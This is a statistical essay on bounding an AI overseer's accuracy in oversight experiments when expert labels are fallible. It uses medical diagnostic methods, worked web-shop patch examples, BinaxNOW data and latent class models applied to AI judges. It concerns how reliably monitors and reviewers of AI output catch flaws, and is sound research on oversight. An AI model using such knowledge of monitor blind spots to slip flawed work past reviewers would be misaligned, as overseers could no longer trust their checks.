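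For the 1,000 patches, the reviewer's sensitivity could now be anywhere from 55% to 100%, and specificity from 88.2% to 98.9%. Each assumed accuracy implies a different flaw rate, which gives each segment a different slope, so the union of the segments is no longer a line. It isn't a rectangle either, because some combinations of values within these ranges are impossible. For example, the reviewer's sensitivity can be 55% only if the engineer's sensitivity and specificity are both at the bottom of their ranges, and the reviewer's specificity is then 88.2%.

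### Assuming independent errors

Medical researchers have long had a formula that gives a single estimate. It assumes conditional independence, meaning that the overseer does equally well on flaws the expert caught and flaws the expert missed, and does equally well on sound outputs whether or not the expert approved them.

The calculation uses the 40 patches that only the reviewer flagged. Let x be the number of flaws the reviewer caught, so that the other 190 − x flags were false alarms. The engineer misses 10% of flaws and passes 95% of sound patches. Under independence, the engineer therefore passed 10% of the reviewer's correct flags and 95% of the reviewer's false alarms:

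0.10x + 0.95(190 − x) = 40.

This gives x = 165.3, which is 93.7% of the 176.5 flaws. The corresponding specificity is 97.0%.

John Gart and Alfred Buck published a correction of this kind in 1966, as did Maurice Staquet and colleagues in 1981. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) showed that the two corrections are algebraically equivalent. In its simulations, with samples of 50 to 1,000 patients, the formula recovered the true sensitivity and specificity well when the errors were independent, whether the new test was better or worse than its reference, but did poorly when the errors were clearly correlated.

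It could also give impossible results when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the patients were ill. When 1% were ill, the average estimate of sensitivity was about five trillion, although a sensitivity can't exceed 1. The formula divides by the reference's positive results minus its expected false positives, and when illness is rare that difference can be close to zero. An oversight experiment would have the same problem if flaws were rare.

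The data can sometimes rule out independence. Emerson, Waikar and colleagues (2018), in *Biomarker validation with an imperfect reference*, show that a table of results is compatible with independence only if the illness rate falls within a limited range. For the 1,000 patches, independence would require a flaw rate between 14.7% and 25.3%, assuming both judges do better than chance. The 17.6% calculated above falls inside this range, so the table is compatible with independence. It isn't evidence for independence, though, because every other point on the segment fits the table equally well.

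A medical example shows how much an estimate can depend on assuming that two tests' errors are independent. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed data from 261 HIV patients who had both a cell test for precancerous anal lesions and a biopsy. The biopsy served as the reference, with an assumed sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 91%. The cell test's apparent sensitivity was 65%. Correcting for the biopsy's errors, on the assumption of independence, raised it to 89%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 95%. If we apply Obradović's formula to the same counts without assuming independence, sensitivity could be anywhere from 37% to 94%. The confidence interval reflects only sampling error, not the much larger uncertainty about whether the errors were independent.

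### Assuming shared errors

Obradović describes shared errors using a *tendency to wrongly agree*, which means that when the reference is wrong about a patient, the test being studied is at least as likely to be wrong as right. The assumption can apply to ill patients, healthy patients or both.

For flawed patches, the assumption means that the reviewer also missed at least half of the 17.6 flaws that the engineer missed, and so caught at most 8.8 of them. For sound patches, it means that the reviewer repeated at least half of the engineer's 41.2 false alarms, so at least 20.6 of the 150 patches that both judges flagged are sound and at most 129.4 are flawed. If both assumptions hold, the reviewer caught at most 8.8 + 129.4 = 138.2 flaws, or 78.3%.

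| Assumption about the engineer and the overlap in errors | Reviewer's sensitivity | Reviewer's specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer always right | 75% | 95% |
| Engineer 90% sensitive and 95% specific, any overlap | 61.7% to 95.0% | 90.1% to 97.3% |
| Same, with a tendency to wrongly agree on flawed patches | 61.7% to 90.0% | 90.1% to 96.2% |
| Same, with a tendency to wrongly agree on sound patches | 61.7% to 83.3% | 90.1% to 94.8% |
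| Same, with both tendencies | 61.7% to 78.3% | 90.1% to 93.7% |
| Same, with independent errors instead | 93.7% | 97.0% |

The lower bounds don't move, because they already come from the case where the judges share as many errors as possible.

Assuming both tendencies gives a range that excludes the 93.7% from the classical correction. This would happen with any reviewer who is right more than half the time on both flawed and sound patches. Under independence, such a reviewer would also be right on more than half of the engineer's mistakes, which contradicts the tendency to wrongly agree. Experimenters therefore can't combine independence with both tendencies for more precision. They have to choose between them, and they can't use the agreement table to decide.

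They should also avoid treating correlated errors as evidence of a tendency to wrongly agree, which is a stronger condition. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which 20% of patients are ill and the reference detects half of them, with no false positives. The new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. When the two tests' results have a 0.4 correlation among ill patients, the new test's apparent sensitivity rises to 96%. Yet it detects 64% of the cases that the reference misses, so it has no tendency to wrongly agree. A researcher who assumed such a tendency would conclude that the sensitivity was at most 73%, which excludes the true value.

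### Which assumption suits an overseer and an expert

Independence is most plausible when the two judges' mistakes have unrelated causes. For example, the engineer might occasionally record a verdict in the wrong spreadsheet row, while the reviewer's mistakes come from misreading code. Independence is less plausible if some flaws are harder to find than others, even if the judges never confer.

Suppose half the flaws are easy and both judges always catch them, while each judge independently catches 60% of the hard ones. Each judge then catches 80% of all flaws. But every flaw the engineer misses is hard, so the reviewer catches only 60% of those and misses 40%. The judges' errors are therefore not independent across all flaws, and the tendency to wrongly agree doesn't hold either. If each judge caught only 40% of the hard flaws, the reviewer would miss 60% of those the engineer missed, and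 the tendency would hold.

The tendency is easiest to defend for flawed patches when both judges rely on the same misleading evidence. They might both read an explanation written by the AI that produced the patch, or run the same incomplete set of tests. It is also plausible when the reviewer has the same training as the engineer but less experience, since a bug that gets past the engineer will probably get past the reviewer too.

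Sound patches need a separate argument. Both judges might distrust an unusual but correct technique and so tend to raise the same false alarms. But the engineer might also raise false alarms over specialised worries that have never occurred to the reviewer, who would then correctly pass those patches. This possibility matters because the assumption about sound patches narrows the range more in the example. By itself, it lowers the upper bound on sensitivity to 83.3%, compared with 90.0% for the assumption about flawed patches.

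For a protocol meant to catch what experts miss, such as review with an AI critic, assuming that the reviewer tends to wrongly agree with the engineer comes close to assuming that the protocol has failed. If this tendency holds for both flawed and sound patches, the reviewer shares at least half of the engineer's errors, and the reviewer's true accuracy can't exceed the apparent accuracy, which is 91% here. The engineer's accuracy is 94.1%, so the assumption by itself implies that the engineer is more accurate. Experimenters can use the assumption to ask how bad the protocol might be, but shouldn't use it to decide whether the protocol outperforms the expert.

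Obradović also mentions the opposite tendency, a *tendency to correctly disagree*, where the new judge is right at least half the time when the reference is wrong. If the reviewer had this tendency on both flawed and sound patches, sensitivity would be between 78.3% and 95.0%. To use this narrower range, experimenters would need to show the tendency on patches where the engineer is known to have erred. Otherwise, they should report the wider range of 61.7% to 95.0%.

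### A COVID-19 test judged against PCR

Obradović's range for BinaxNOW, the rapid antigen test, comes from the same calculation. The case is simpler because researchers generally assume that PCR gives no false positives. The authorisation study covered 460 people with recent symptoms:

| | PCR positive | PCR negative |
|---|---|---|
| Antigen test positive | 99 | 5 |
| Antigen test negative | 18 | 338 |

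The apparent sensitivity is 99/117 = 84.6%. Obradović assumes that PCR detects 90% of infections, so the 117 positive results imply 130 infected people, 13 of whom PCR missed. The antigen test was positive for only 5 people with a negative PCR result, so it caught between 0 and 5 of those 13. In total, it caught between 99 and 104 of the 130 infections, a sensitivity of 76.1% to 80.0%. The US Food and Drug Administration had granted emergency authorisations to tests with an estimated sensitivity of at least 80%, so BinaxNOW would meet that standard only at the top of its range.

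The tendency to wrongly agree is plausible here for infected people. PCR almost always detects the virus when it is in the sample, and most of its misses happen because the swab picked up none. An antigen test on a swab from the same part of the nose will probably miss those infections too. However, the assumption doesn't change the bound for this group, because it implies that the antigen test catches at most 6.5 of the 13 missed infections, and the data already limit that number to 5.

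The assumption did matter for one group in an independent study at a community testing site. Among 877 people without symptoms, it roughly halved the width of the range. Obradović compares the results with two earlier methods:

| Group | Apparent sensitivity | Thibodeau (1981) | Emerson and colleagues (2018) | Obradović, with the tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation study, 460 with symptoms | 84.6% | 76.1% to 84.6% | 76.1% to 80.0% | 76.1% to 80.0% |
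| Independent study, 929 with symptoms | 81.9% | 73.7% to 81.9% | 73.7% to 74.4% | 73.7% to 74.4% |
| Independent study, 877 without symptoms | 68.8% | 61.9% to 68.8% | 61.9% to 71.2% | 61.9% to 66.9% |

Thibodeau assumed that the two tests are positively correlated and that the reference is at least as accurate as the new test. Under these assumptions, the upper bound equals the apparent sensitivity in all three groups. The assumption about accuracy would be poorly suited to an oversight experiment that tests whether the overseer has outperformed the expert.

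Emerson and colleagues made no such assumption, and their range for sensitivity matches Obradović's when the tendency is left out. They sketched an argument for separate bounds on sensitivity and specificity but didn't discuss whether the bounds were sharp or which pairs of values could occur together. Anyone using either of the earlier methods to estimate infection rates in a newly screened population would therefore have to work with the full rectangle of pairs that the separate bounds allow.

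The BinaxNOW results depend heavily on the assumption that PCR's sensitivity is 90%. When Obradović let it vary between 80% and 90%, the lower bound for the authorisation study fell to 67.7%, while the upper bound stayed at 80.0%. Obradović also reports that the apparent sensitivity is too high for any PCR sensitivity below 100%, but that conclusion assumes a tendency to wrongly agree. Without that assumption, the apparent sensitivity of 84.6% can be shown from the counts to be too high only if PCR catches less than about 95% of infections.

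Emerson and colleagues found that bounds of this kind are sometimes tight enough to be useful and sometimes very wide. The range for BinaxNOW is only four points wide, compared with 33 for the patches, mainly because PCR is assumed never to give a false positive. If the engineer likewise never flagged a sound patch but still caught 90% of flaws, the same 1,000 verdicts would put the reviewer's sensitivity between 67.5% and 77.5%. Because most patches are sound, even a 5% false alarm rate makes 41 of the engineer's 200 flags wrong. Experimenters could remove most of these false alarms by having the engineer demonstrate each flaw, for example with a test purchase in which the shop charges the customer twice. The engineer would probably then flag fewer real flaws, so the experimenters would have to lower the engineer's assumed sensitivity.

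## What a second expert label adds

All the bounds so far depend on an assumption about how often the engineer is wrong. We can learn more about that error rate by having a second engineer label the same 200 patches without seeing the first engineer's verdicts. Suppose the two engineers disagree on 40 of them, or 20%.

### Half the disagreement plus the shared errors

Each of those 40 disagreements is one engineer's error, and each shared error counts twice, once for each engineer. Dividing the total by two gives the average for one engineer:

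**experts' average error rate = half their disagreement rate + their shared error rate.**

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, write the same identity in terms of the agreement rate, which equals one minus the sum of the two error rates, plus twice the shared error rate.

For these engineers, the average error rate is 10% plus the percentage of cases where both give the same wrong verdict. The average therefore has a floor of 10%, but it could be as high as 90% if both were wrong on all 160 agreements. The floor applies only to the average, since one engineer could be perfect and the other wrong on all 40 disagreements. With more than two possible verdicts, the average can be higher than this formula gives, but the floor still holds. Corrada-Emmanuel's no-knowledge alarms rely on the same floor.

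A ceiling requires an assumption about shared errors:

| Assumption about the two engineers | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10% to 90% |
| Each is right on at least half of the other's mistakes | 10% to 20% |
| They share errors on 3% of patches | 13% |
| They are equally accurate and err independently | 11.3% |

In the last row, the shared error rate is e², so e = 0.10 + e². Solving for e gives 11.3%, or 88.7% if both engineers are worse than chance. In the second row, two equally accurate engineers share at most half of their errors, so e ≤ 0.10 + e/2, which gives e ≤ 20%.

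That ceiling doesn't require equal accuracy. If the first engineer is right on at least half of the second's errors, the errors they share can't outnumber the errors that only the second makes. The first engineer's total errors therefore can't exceed the 40 disagreements. In general, an expert who meets this condition has an error rate no higher than the disagreement rate. The condition fails when most errors come from bugs so subtle that each engineer usually misses them.

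### Turning Cohen's kappa into bounds

Researchers often report agreement between experts as Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the experts would agree if each gave verdicts at random but at their usual rates. Two engineers who each flag half the patches would agree on 50% by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each flagged only 10%, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same 80% agreement would give a slightly negative kappa.

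A change in the labelling instructions can shift chance agreement. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people labelled 120 AI agent episodes. They found it comparatively hard to agree on whether an agent had complied with its policy, so they met once to settle the criterion and then judged compliance again separately. Both called more episodes compliant the second time, which raised chance agreement. Such a meeting can turn disagreements into shared errors if the new criterion is wrong.

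Kunz, Augustin and Küchenhoff (2010), in *Partially Identified Prevalence Estimation under Misclassification using the Kappa Coefficient*, derived bounds from kappa and the flag rate, the share of items that a rater flags. They assume that the two raters have the same sensitivity and specificity, do better than chance, and make conditionally independent errors. If f is the flag rate and κ is kappa, then:

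- sensitivity is between f + κ(1 − f) and 1;
- specificity is between 1 − f + κf and 1;
- the flaw rate is between f ÷ [f + (1 − f)/κ] and f ÷ [f + κ(1 − f)].

With a flag rate of 0.5 and a kappa of 0.6, the engineers' sensitivity and specificity are each between 80% and 100%, and the flaw rate is between 37.5% and 62.5%. These bounds are sharp, but the three values depend on each other. If the engineers catch every flaw, they flag 20% of sound patches, and the flaw rate is 37.5%. If they never flag a sound patch, they miss 20% of the flaws, and the flaw rate is 62.5%.

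In this example, the assumptions narrow the engineers' overall error rate to between 11.3% and 12.5%, but leave their false approval rate anywhere from 0% to 20%. In *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, Omurtag and Fenton (2012) also get a range from kappa, unless they add the assumption that sensitivity equals specificity, which gives them a single answer. Here that assumption would make both 88.7%.

Kunz and colleagues applied their bounds to a study of tooth decay in Flemish children. In three of the study's years, its regular examiners and a senior "gold standard" examiner had checked some of the same children, between 120 and 157 each time. Kunz and colleagues treated the senior examiner as one more fallible rater.

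| Age | Children recorded as having decay | Kappa | True share with decay | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.8% | 0.577 | 7.2% to 18.8% | 62.7% to 100% | 95.0% to 100% |
| 8 | 28.0% | 0.602 | 19.0% to 39.3% | 71.4% to 100% | 88.9% to 100% |
| 10 | 38.0% | 0.746 | 31.4% to 45.1% | 84.3% to 100% | 90.3% to 100% |

More than 3,000 children were examined at each age, so the recorded shares have standard errors below one percentage point. The ranges are wide because the examiners often disagreed. Including sampling error, mostly from the small comparison groups, widens the first range to between 5.7% and 21.9%. An earlier method that treated the senior examiner as always right gave 30.6% for the ten-year-olds, just below the range in the table.

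These ranges depend on the assumption that the raters err independently. With a kappa of 1, the formulas give both raters a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, because raters who err independently would sometimes err on different items and so disagree. Without that assumption, perfect agreement does not guarantee that either rater is accurate.

### Using the overseer as a third rater

Two labels leave even more uncertainty if we don't assume that both raters are equally accurate. Their agreement table has four cells that add up to 100%, so it provides three independent numbers. As *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence* explains for a pair of malaria tests, there are five unknowns even when the raters err independently: the prevalence (here, the flaw rate), two sensitivities and two specificities.

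*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) gives an example in which two annotators both answer yes on 31% of items, both answer no on 31%, and disagree on the remaining 38%. Suppose we know that the right answer is yes for half the items, that each annotator is equally accurate on yes items and no items, and that their errors are independent. One annotator could still be 90% accurate and the other 65%, or both could be 74.5% accurate. Either annotator's accuracy could be anywhere from 62% to 100%.

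Adding a third rater brings the number of unknowns to seven, and the eight possible combinations of verdicts provide seven independent numbers. *Comparison of the Automated OvaCyte Telenostic Faecal Analyser* uses this kind of model to compare three ways of counting parasite eggs in horse dung. In an oversight experiment, the overseer can be the third rater, so experimenters can estimate its accuracy without assuming an error rate for the experts.

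The calculation is easiest if all three judges' errors are independent and each judge errs equally often on flawed and sound patches. For any two judges,

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂),

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates. Platanios and colleagues use this relationship to solve for three error rates from three agreement rates.

Suppose the engineers agree with each other on 80% of patches, and the reviewer agrees with each of them on 82%. Because the reviewer agrees with both equally often, the engineers must have the same error rate, e. Then (1 − 2e)² = 0.60, so e is 11.3%. The reviewer's error rate, r, satisfies 0.64 = 0.775 × (1 − 2r), so r is 8.7%. The experimenters would have found, without an answer key, that the reviewer is 91.3% accurate and the engineers are 88.7% accurate.

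*Latent class models* extend this approach by allowing separate error rates for flawed and sound items, treating the true answer as a latent, or hidden, class. The best-known version in machine learning is the Dawid–Skene model of 1979. It gives each rater a *confusion matrix*, which records how often the rater gives each verdict for each possible true answer (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*). A standard algorithm starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority verdict on each item, and uses it to estimate the confusion matrices. It then uses those matrices to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

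Swapping "flawed" and "sound" throughout the solution fits the data equally well, so researchers also have to assume that at least one particular rater does better than chance. The raters don't all have to label every item. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) shows that overlaps between pairs of raters can be enough, for instance if each class has a rater who is very reliable on it.

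Siu Hui and Stephen Walter found in 1980 that two raters are enough if the items come from two groups with different flaw rates. Suppose the reviewer and one engineer judge patches from two AI agents:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags | 24% | 45% |
| Engineer flags | 22% | 47.5% |
| Both flag | 14.8% | 36.25% |

If the judges err independently and do better than chance, these six numbers determine the six unknowns. The solution is that 20% of the first agent's patches and 50% of the second's are flawed, the reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the engineer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

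This method assumes that each judge is equally good on both agents' patches. It would fail if the second agent's bugs were easier to spot as well as more common. Hanada and Futami add that the estimates become unstable when the two groups have similar flaw rates. They also point out that the method uses six numbers to estimate six unknowns, so no data are left to test the assumptions.

### How shared errors mislead latent class models

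Suppose two engineers are each right on 80% of patches and share most of their errors, so that both are wrong on 15%. The reviewer is right on 90%, and the reviewer's errors are unrelated to theirs. The engineers then agree with each other on 90% of patches, and the reviewer agrees with each of them on 74%. Putting these figures into the independence formula gives:

| | True accuracy | Estimate assuming independence |
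|---|---|---|
| Each engineer | 80% | 94.7% |
| Reviewer | 90% | 76.8% |

The formula ranks the judges in the wrong order because it assumes their errors are independent. Under that assumption, the two engineers could agree so often only if both were accurate, so disagreeing with them lowers the reviewer's estimated accuracy. This is a serious problem for oversight research because a protocol that catches what experts miss will produce this same pattern. Researchers can't detect the mistake from the three agreement rates, since the formula fits them perfectly.

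Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found the same problem in simulations with five medical tests. Four were similar, like different blood tests for the same antibodies, and the fifth was a culture test with a specificity of 99%. When the four similar tests made correlated errors on infected patients, a model that assumed independence underestimated the culture test's specificity. The model's 95% intervals for that specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of the simulated datasets.

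Keddie and colleagues also reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients in Thailand. The estimated sensitivity of the culture test depended on how they modelled the errors of the four antibody tests:

| Antibody tests' errors | Culture test's sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Independent | 61% |
| Correlated among infected patients | 60% |
| Correlated among uninfected patients | 74% |
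| Correlated among both | 67% |

The last model fitted the data best. Five tests provide 31 independent numbers, enough to estimate some correlations and compare models. Three raters don't provide enough to do either, so any allowance for correlated errors has to come from an outside assumption.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out that AI judges are unlikely to meet the independence assumption because they often have similar training data, designs and prompts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the Dawid–Skene method combined the verdicts of nine AI judges on a language-reasoning dataset and was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. Dawid–Skene did slightly better than the majority vote on another dataset.

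Latent class models are still often better than treating a fallible expert as a gold standard. When Keddie and colleagues assumed that the culture test was perfect, their intervals never contained the true specificity of the other four tests. Platanios and colleagues estimated accuracies to within a few percentage points on two real datasets, using a version that chooses the solution with the least dependence between errors. But some of their classifiers were designed to use different evidence, such as a noun phrase's spelling or the words around it. There is much less reason to expect independent errors from two engineers reading the same patch.

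### Bounding the overseer without independence

Experimenters who don't want to assume independence can limit the experts' shared error rate instead. In the example with 80% agreement between the engineers, suppose they share errors on at most 3% of patches. There are three groups:

| Group | Share of patches | Reviewer is right on |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers agree, and the reviewer matches them | 72% | 69% to 72% |
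| Engineers agree, and the reviewer differs | 8% | 0% to 3% |
| Engineers split | 20% | 0% to 20% |

The reviewer is wrong in the first group only where both engineers are wrong, and right in the second group only where both are wrong. In the third group, the reviewer agrees with one engineer in each case, but the table doesn't show which engineer was right.

The reviewer's accuracy is lowest, at 72 − 3 = **69%**, if the reviewer repeats every shared error and always sides with the wrong engineer. It is highest, at 72 + 3 + 20 = **95%**, if every shared error falls in the second group and the reviewer always sides with the right engineer. In general, if M is the share on which the reviewer matches both experts, D is the share on which the experts split, and t is the limit on shared expert error, then

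**M − t ≤ overseer accuracy ≤ M + t + D.**

If t is larger than the second group's share, that share replaces t in the upper bound. Of the 26 points in the range, 20 come from the splits and 6 from possible shared errors. The range includes the latent class estimate of 91.3%, along with many values below the engineers' accuracy.

A second label does not necessarily give a narrower range than the A ± e rule. If the reviewer sides with each engineer equally often, the apparent accuracy against either one is 82%. With a 13% limit on one engineer's errors, the rule gives the same range as the two labels, 69% to 95%. But with the second label, experimenters have to defend a 3% limit on shared errors instead of a 13% limit on all of one engineer's errors. The second label also guards against overconfidence. With one engineer and a 5% error limit, experimenters would have reported a range of 77%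 to 87%, but the second engineer's labels show that this limit can't hold for both engineers.

### What to do when the experts split

Researchers sometimes drop the items on which experts disagree. Here that would leave 80% of the patches, and the reviewer would match the engineers on 72/80 = 90% of them. Allowing for the shared errors, the reviewer's true accuracy on those patches is between 86.3% and 93.8%. This range is much narrower, but it describes an easier set of patches. The reviewer could be right on all or none of the dropped patches, so the range for the whole batch remains 69% to 95%.

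*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 AI models with human annotators. In studies where the annotators were fairly consistent, the models' agreement with one human averaged about 0.89 on texts where two other humans agreed, but only 0.66 where those two disagreed. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to unclear texts or instructions. The third human is probably also less reliable on those texts, so the models' accuracy may drop less than their agreement does.

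Another option is to decide in advance how to label splits. *Tiny Moves* (2026) counts an error as present only if both human annotators flag it. Applied to the web shop, this rule would label all the split patches sound. The answer key would contain fewer false alarms, but a reviewer who caught a real flaw that only one engineer had noticed would be marked wrong. More generally, Jenniskens and colleagues (2018) warn in *Dichotomization of the reference standard* that forcing expert panels to give yes-or-no answers on uncertain cases can bias accuracy estimates.

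Asking a third expert about the splits adds information. Suppose the third engineer is always right on these patches, which make up 20% of the batch, and the reviewer sided with the correct engineer on patches making up 14% of the batch. The reviewer's accuracy is then 72 + 14 = 86%, give or take the 3 points of shared error, so the range narrows to between 83% and 89%. If the third engineer may mislabel up to another 2% of the batch, the range widens to between 81% and 91%.

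*Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* used this design to build an answer key for gum-disease diagnoses. Two specialists labelled every case without seeing the AI models' answers. They settled five of their disagreements by discussion and sent the other seven to a third specialist, who also didn't see the AI answers. The AI answers didn't affect which cases were reviewed, so the procedure didn't automatically favour the models. However, the third specialist saw only the written summaries given to the models, not the full charts and X-rays. If a summary was misleading, the specialist and the models could easily have made the same mistake.

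A third label won't settle a split caused by an ambiguous patch. If both verdicts are reasonable on a quarter of the split patches, or 5% of the batch, the reviewer is right on those patches with either verdict, and the lower bound on the reviewer's accuracy rises from 69% to 74%. Those splits are also no longer evidence of expert error, so the floor on the engineers' average error rate falls from 10% to 7.5%.

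### Second labels only for hard items

Expert time is expensive, so experimenters may want second labels only where they seem most useful. Suppose the first engineer marks 50 of 200 patches as hard, and a second engineer labels only those. The experimenters can bound each part separately and add the results:

| | 150 easy patches, one label | 50 hard patches, two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Reviewer agrees with the engineer on 141 | Engineers agree on 30 (reviewer matches 24) and split on 20 |
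| Assumed limit | Engineer wrong on at most 3 | Engineers share at most 3 errors |
| Patches the reviewer gets right | 138 to 144 | 21 to 47 |

Altogether, the reviewer is right on between 159 and 191 patches, or 79.5% to 95.5%.

The engineers disagree on 40% of the hard patches, so their average error rate there is at least 20%. This bound doesn't apply to the easy patches, and applying the 40% figure to the whole batch would probably make the engineers look much worse than they are. Testing the assumption that the first engineer made at most three errors on the easy patches would require second labels on a random sample of those patches too.

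Rechecking only the patches on which the reviewer and the engineer disagree is riskier. Medical researchers call this *discrepant resolution*. In the original web-shop example, the reviewer and the first engineer disagreed on 30 of 200 patches. Suppose a second engineer who is always right rechecks only those 30 and finds that the reviewer was right on 18. The reviewer's score rises from 170 to 188, or from 85% to 94%. This kind of rechecking can never lower the score, because patches that the reviewer and the first engineer both got wrong are not rechecked and still count as correct. An appendix to the FDA guidance covers the problems with this practice.

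It does show whether the reviewer or the first engineer is more accurate, though. The reviewer was right on 18 of their disagreements and the first engineer on 12, so the reviewer got 6 more patches right, a difference of three percentage points, however many errors they share. The reviewer's accuracy could still be anywhere from 9% to 94%.

*Accuracy of DentalMonitoring's artificial intelligence* describes a recent evaluation with this design. A panel of experts checked photographs of dental braces, and an outside expert reviewed only the cases where the AI system disagreed with the panel. The outside expert saw both earlier answers, which could have influenced the final verdict. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) recommend rechecking at least some of the cases where the two methods agree. In the web shop, that would mean sending the second engineer all 30 disagreements and a random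 sample of the 170 agreements.

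## Justifying a limit on expert error

Every bound so far needs a number from outside the agreement table, such as the largest share of labels the engineer might have got wrong. Collecting more verdicts can't supply that number. Xiaohong Chen, Ashesh Rambachan and Elie Tamer prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (June 2026) for panels of AI judges that sort items into positive and negative, such as toxic and harmless texts.

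Let θ be the share of items that are truly positive, and p(u) the share that receive a particular pattern of votes u. Then

p(u) = θ × q₁(u) + (1 − θ) × q₀(u),

where q₁(u) and q₀(u) are the shares of positive and negative items that receive that pattern. The experimenters observe only p. If the votes had nothing to do with the truth, q₁ and q₀ would both equal p, and the equation would hold for every θ from 0 to 1. The data can't rule this out, however many judges vote and however often they agree.

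It seems safe to assume that positive items draw at least as many positive votes as negative items do, but this assumption still allows θ to be anything from 0 to 1. Even useless judges satisfy it, because they give both kinds of item equally many positive votes. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer also show that any method whose 95% confidence interval is valid under such weak assumptions must return the whole range at least 90% of the time. A method that routinely gives narrower intervals is relying on a stronger assumption, stated or not. The proof doesn't depend on the judges being AI systems, so it also applies to a panel of engineers.

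### From error rates to bounds

Outside evidence about a judge's error rates does narrow the range. Suppose tests on items with known answers show that a judge catches at least a share *a* of positive items and passes at least a share *b* of negative ones. If the judge flags a share *m* of a new batch, two limits follow:

- Correct flags make up at least aθ of the batch, so θ is at most m/a.
- Correct flags make up at most θ of the batch and false alarms at most (1 − b)(1 − θ), so θ is at least (m + b − 1)/b.

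The engineer in the earlier example flagged 200 of 1,000 patches. If we know only that this engineer catches *at least* 90% of flaws and passes *at least* 95% of sound patches, the flaw rate lies between 15.8% and 22.2%. Treating both figures as exact gave 17.6%. The engineer's overall error rate is highest when both figures are at their minimums, which gives an expert error limit of 5.9%.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer tried the method on 1,000 texts that experts had already labeled toxic (65.0%) or harmless. Three AI judges (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2) had voted on each text.

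| Information used | Range for the toxic share |
|---|---|
| Each named judge's votes, with measured error rates at face value | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| The same votes, allowing for sampling error in the measured rates | 46.8% to 74.4% |
| Only the number of toxic votes per text, with average error rates at face value | 34.8% to 73.1% |

The top row comes entirely from GPT-4, which flagged 56.2% of the texts, caught 79.5% of the toxic ones and passed 87.1% of the harmless ones. The other two judges were less accurate and gave wider ranges that contain GPT-4's. If the experimenters have only vote counts, they can't tell GPT-4's votes from Claude-2's and have to use the panel's average error rates, which nearly doubles the width of the range.

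These models date from 2023, and Claude-2 caught only 34.5% of the toxic texts, so the widths don't indicate what current judges would give. The calibration was also unusually favourable, because the same 1,000 texts supplied both the error rates and the votes, which in practice would come from different items. Each of the study's three human annotators matched the experts' ruling on only 84% to 86% of the texts, so a 10% error limit would have been too low for all of them.

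Experimenters could go further and measure how often each combination of votes is right, but that takes many labels. Seven judges giving yes-or-no verdicts can produce 128 combinations, most of them rare. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared this approach with simpler ones that average or weight the judges. The simpler ones had lower error in 16 of 20 tests.

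### Where a limit can come from

Experimenters can ask better-qualified experts to relabel a random sample of the first expert's work and count the mistakes. Better-qualified experts are the scarcest kind of labour, and the count understates the error rate if they defer to the original labels or share the first expert's blind spots.

Hiding the original label from auditors reduces their deference to it. *HEART-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models choose as a given character would. For its audit, three experts answered 176 questions without seeing the answer key. All three matched the key on 157 questions, and two of the three matched it on the other 19. A fourth expert reviewed those 19 and upheld the key every time, but knew which answer was keyed when comparing it with the alternatives, so those rulings are weaker evidence than the blind answers.

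An AI judge could do the relabelling more cheaply, but experimenters would first need human labels to measure its error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which estimating a model's accuracy to within a ten-point interval takes about 200 such labels. The method treats these labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compares calibrating a judge this way with having people check a random sample of the model's answers. Calibrating the judge required fewer human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of a model with an AI judge on a multiple-choice test, and in none on a test with images.

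**Planted flaws.** Experimenters who insert a bug themselves know the right answer, so they can measure how many planted flaws the engineer catches and, unusually, how many the engineer and reviewer both miss. Writing believable flaws takes skilled work. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated solutions for oversight research, experts wrote wrong solutions to science questions, with instructions to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet.

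A flaw that can fool a non-expert may still be easy for an expert to catch, and people may plant different flaws from those an AI produces by accident. Suppose the engineer catches 90% of planted flaws but only 75% of natural ones, and flags 200 of 1,000 patches with a specificity of 95%. The real flaw rate is then 21.4% and the engineer's error rate is 9.3%, but using the catch rate for planted flaws would give estimates of 17.6% and 5.9%. Experimenters also need patches they know to be sound, because planted flaws provide no evidence about false alarms.

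Proofs and executable tests let a computer check some answers without relying on an expert's opinion. But someone has to write the test or formal statement, and many contracts and research reports can't be checked this way. The check may also test the wrong thing, as OpenAI found when it audited coding tests that rejected working solutions.

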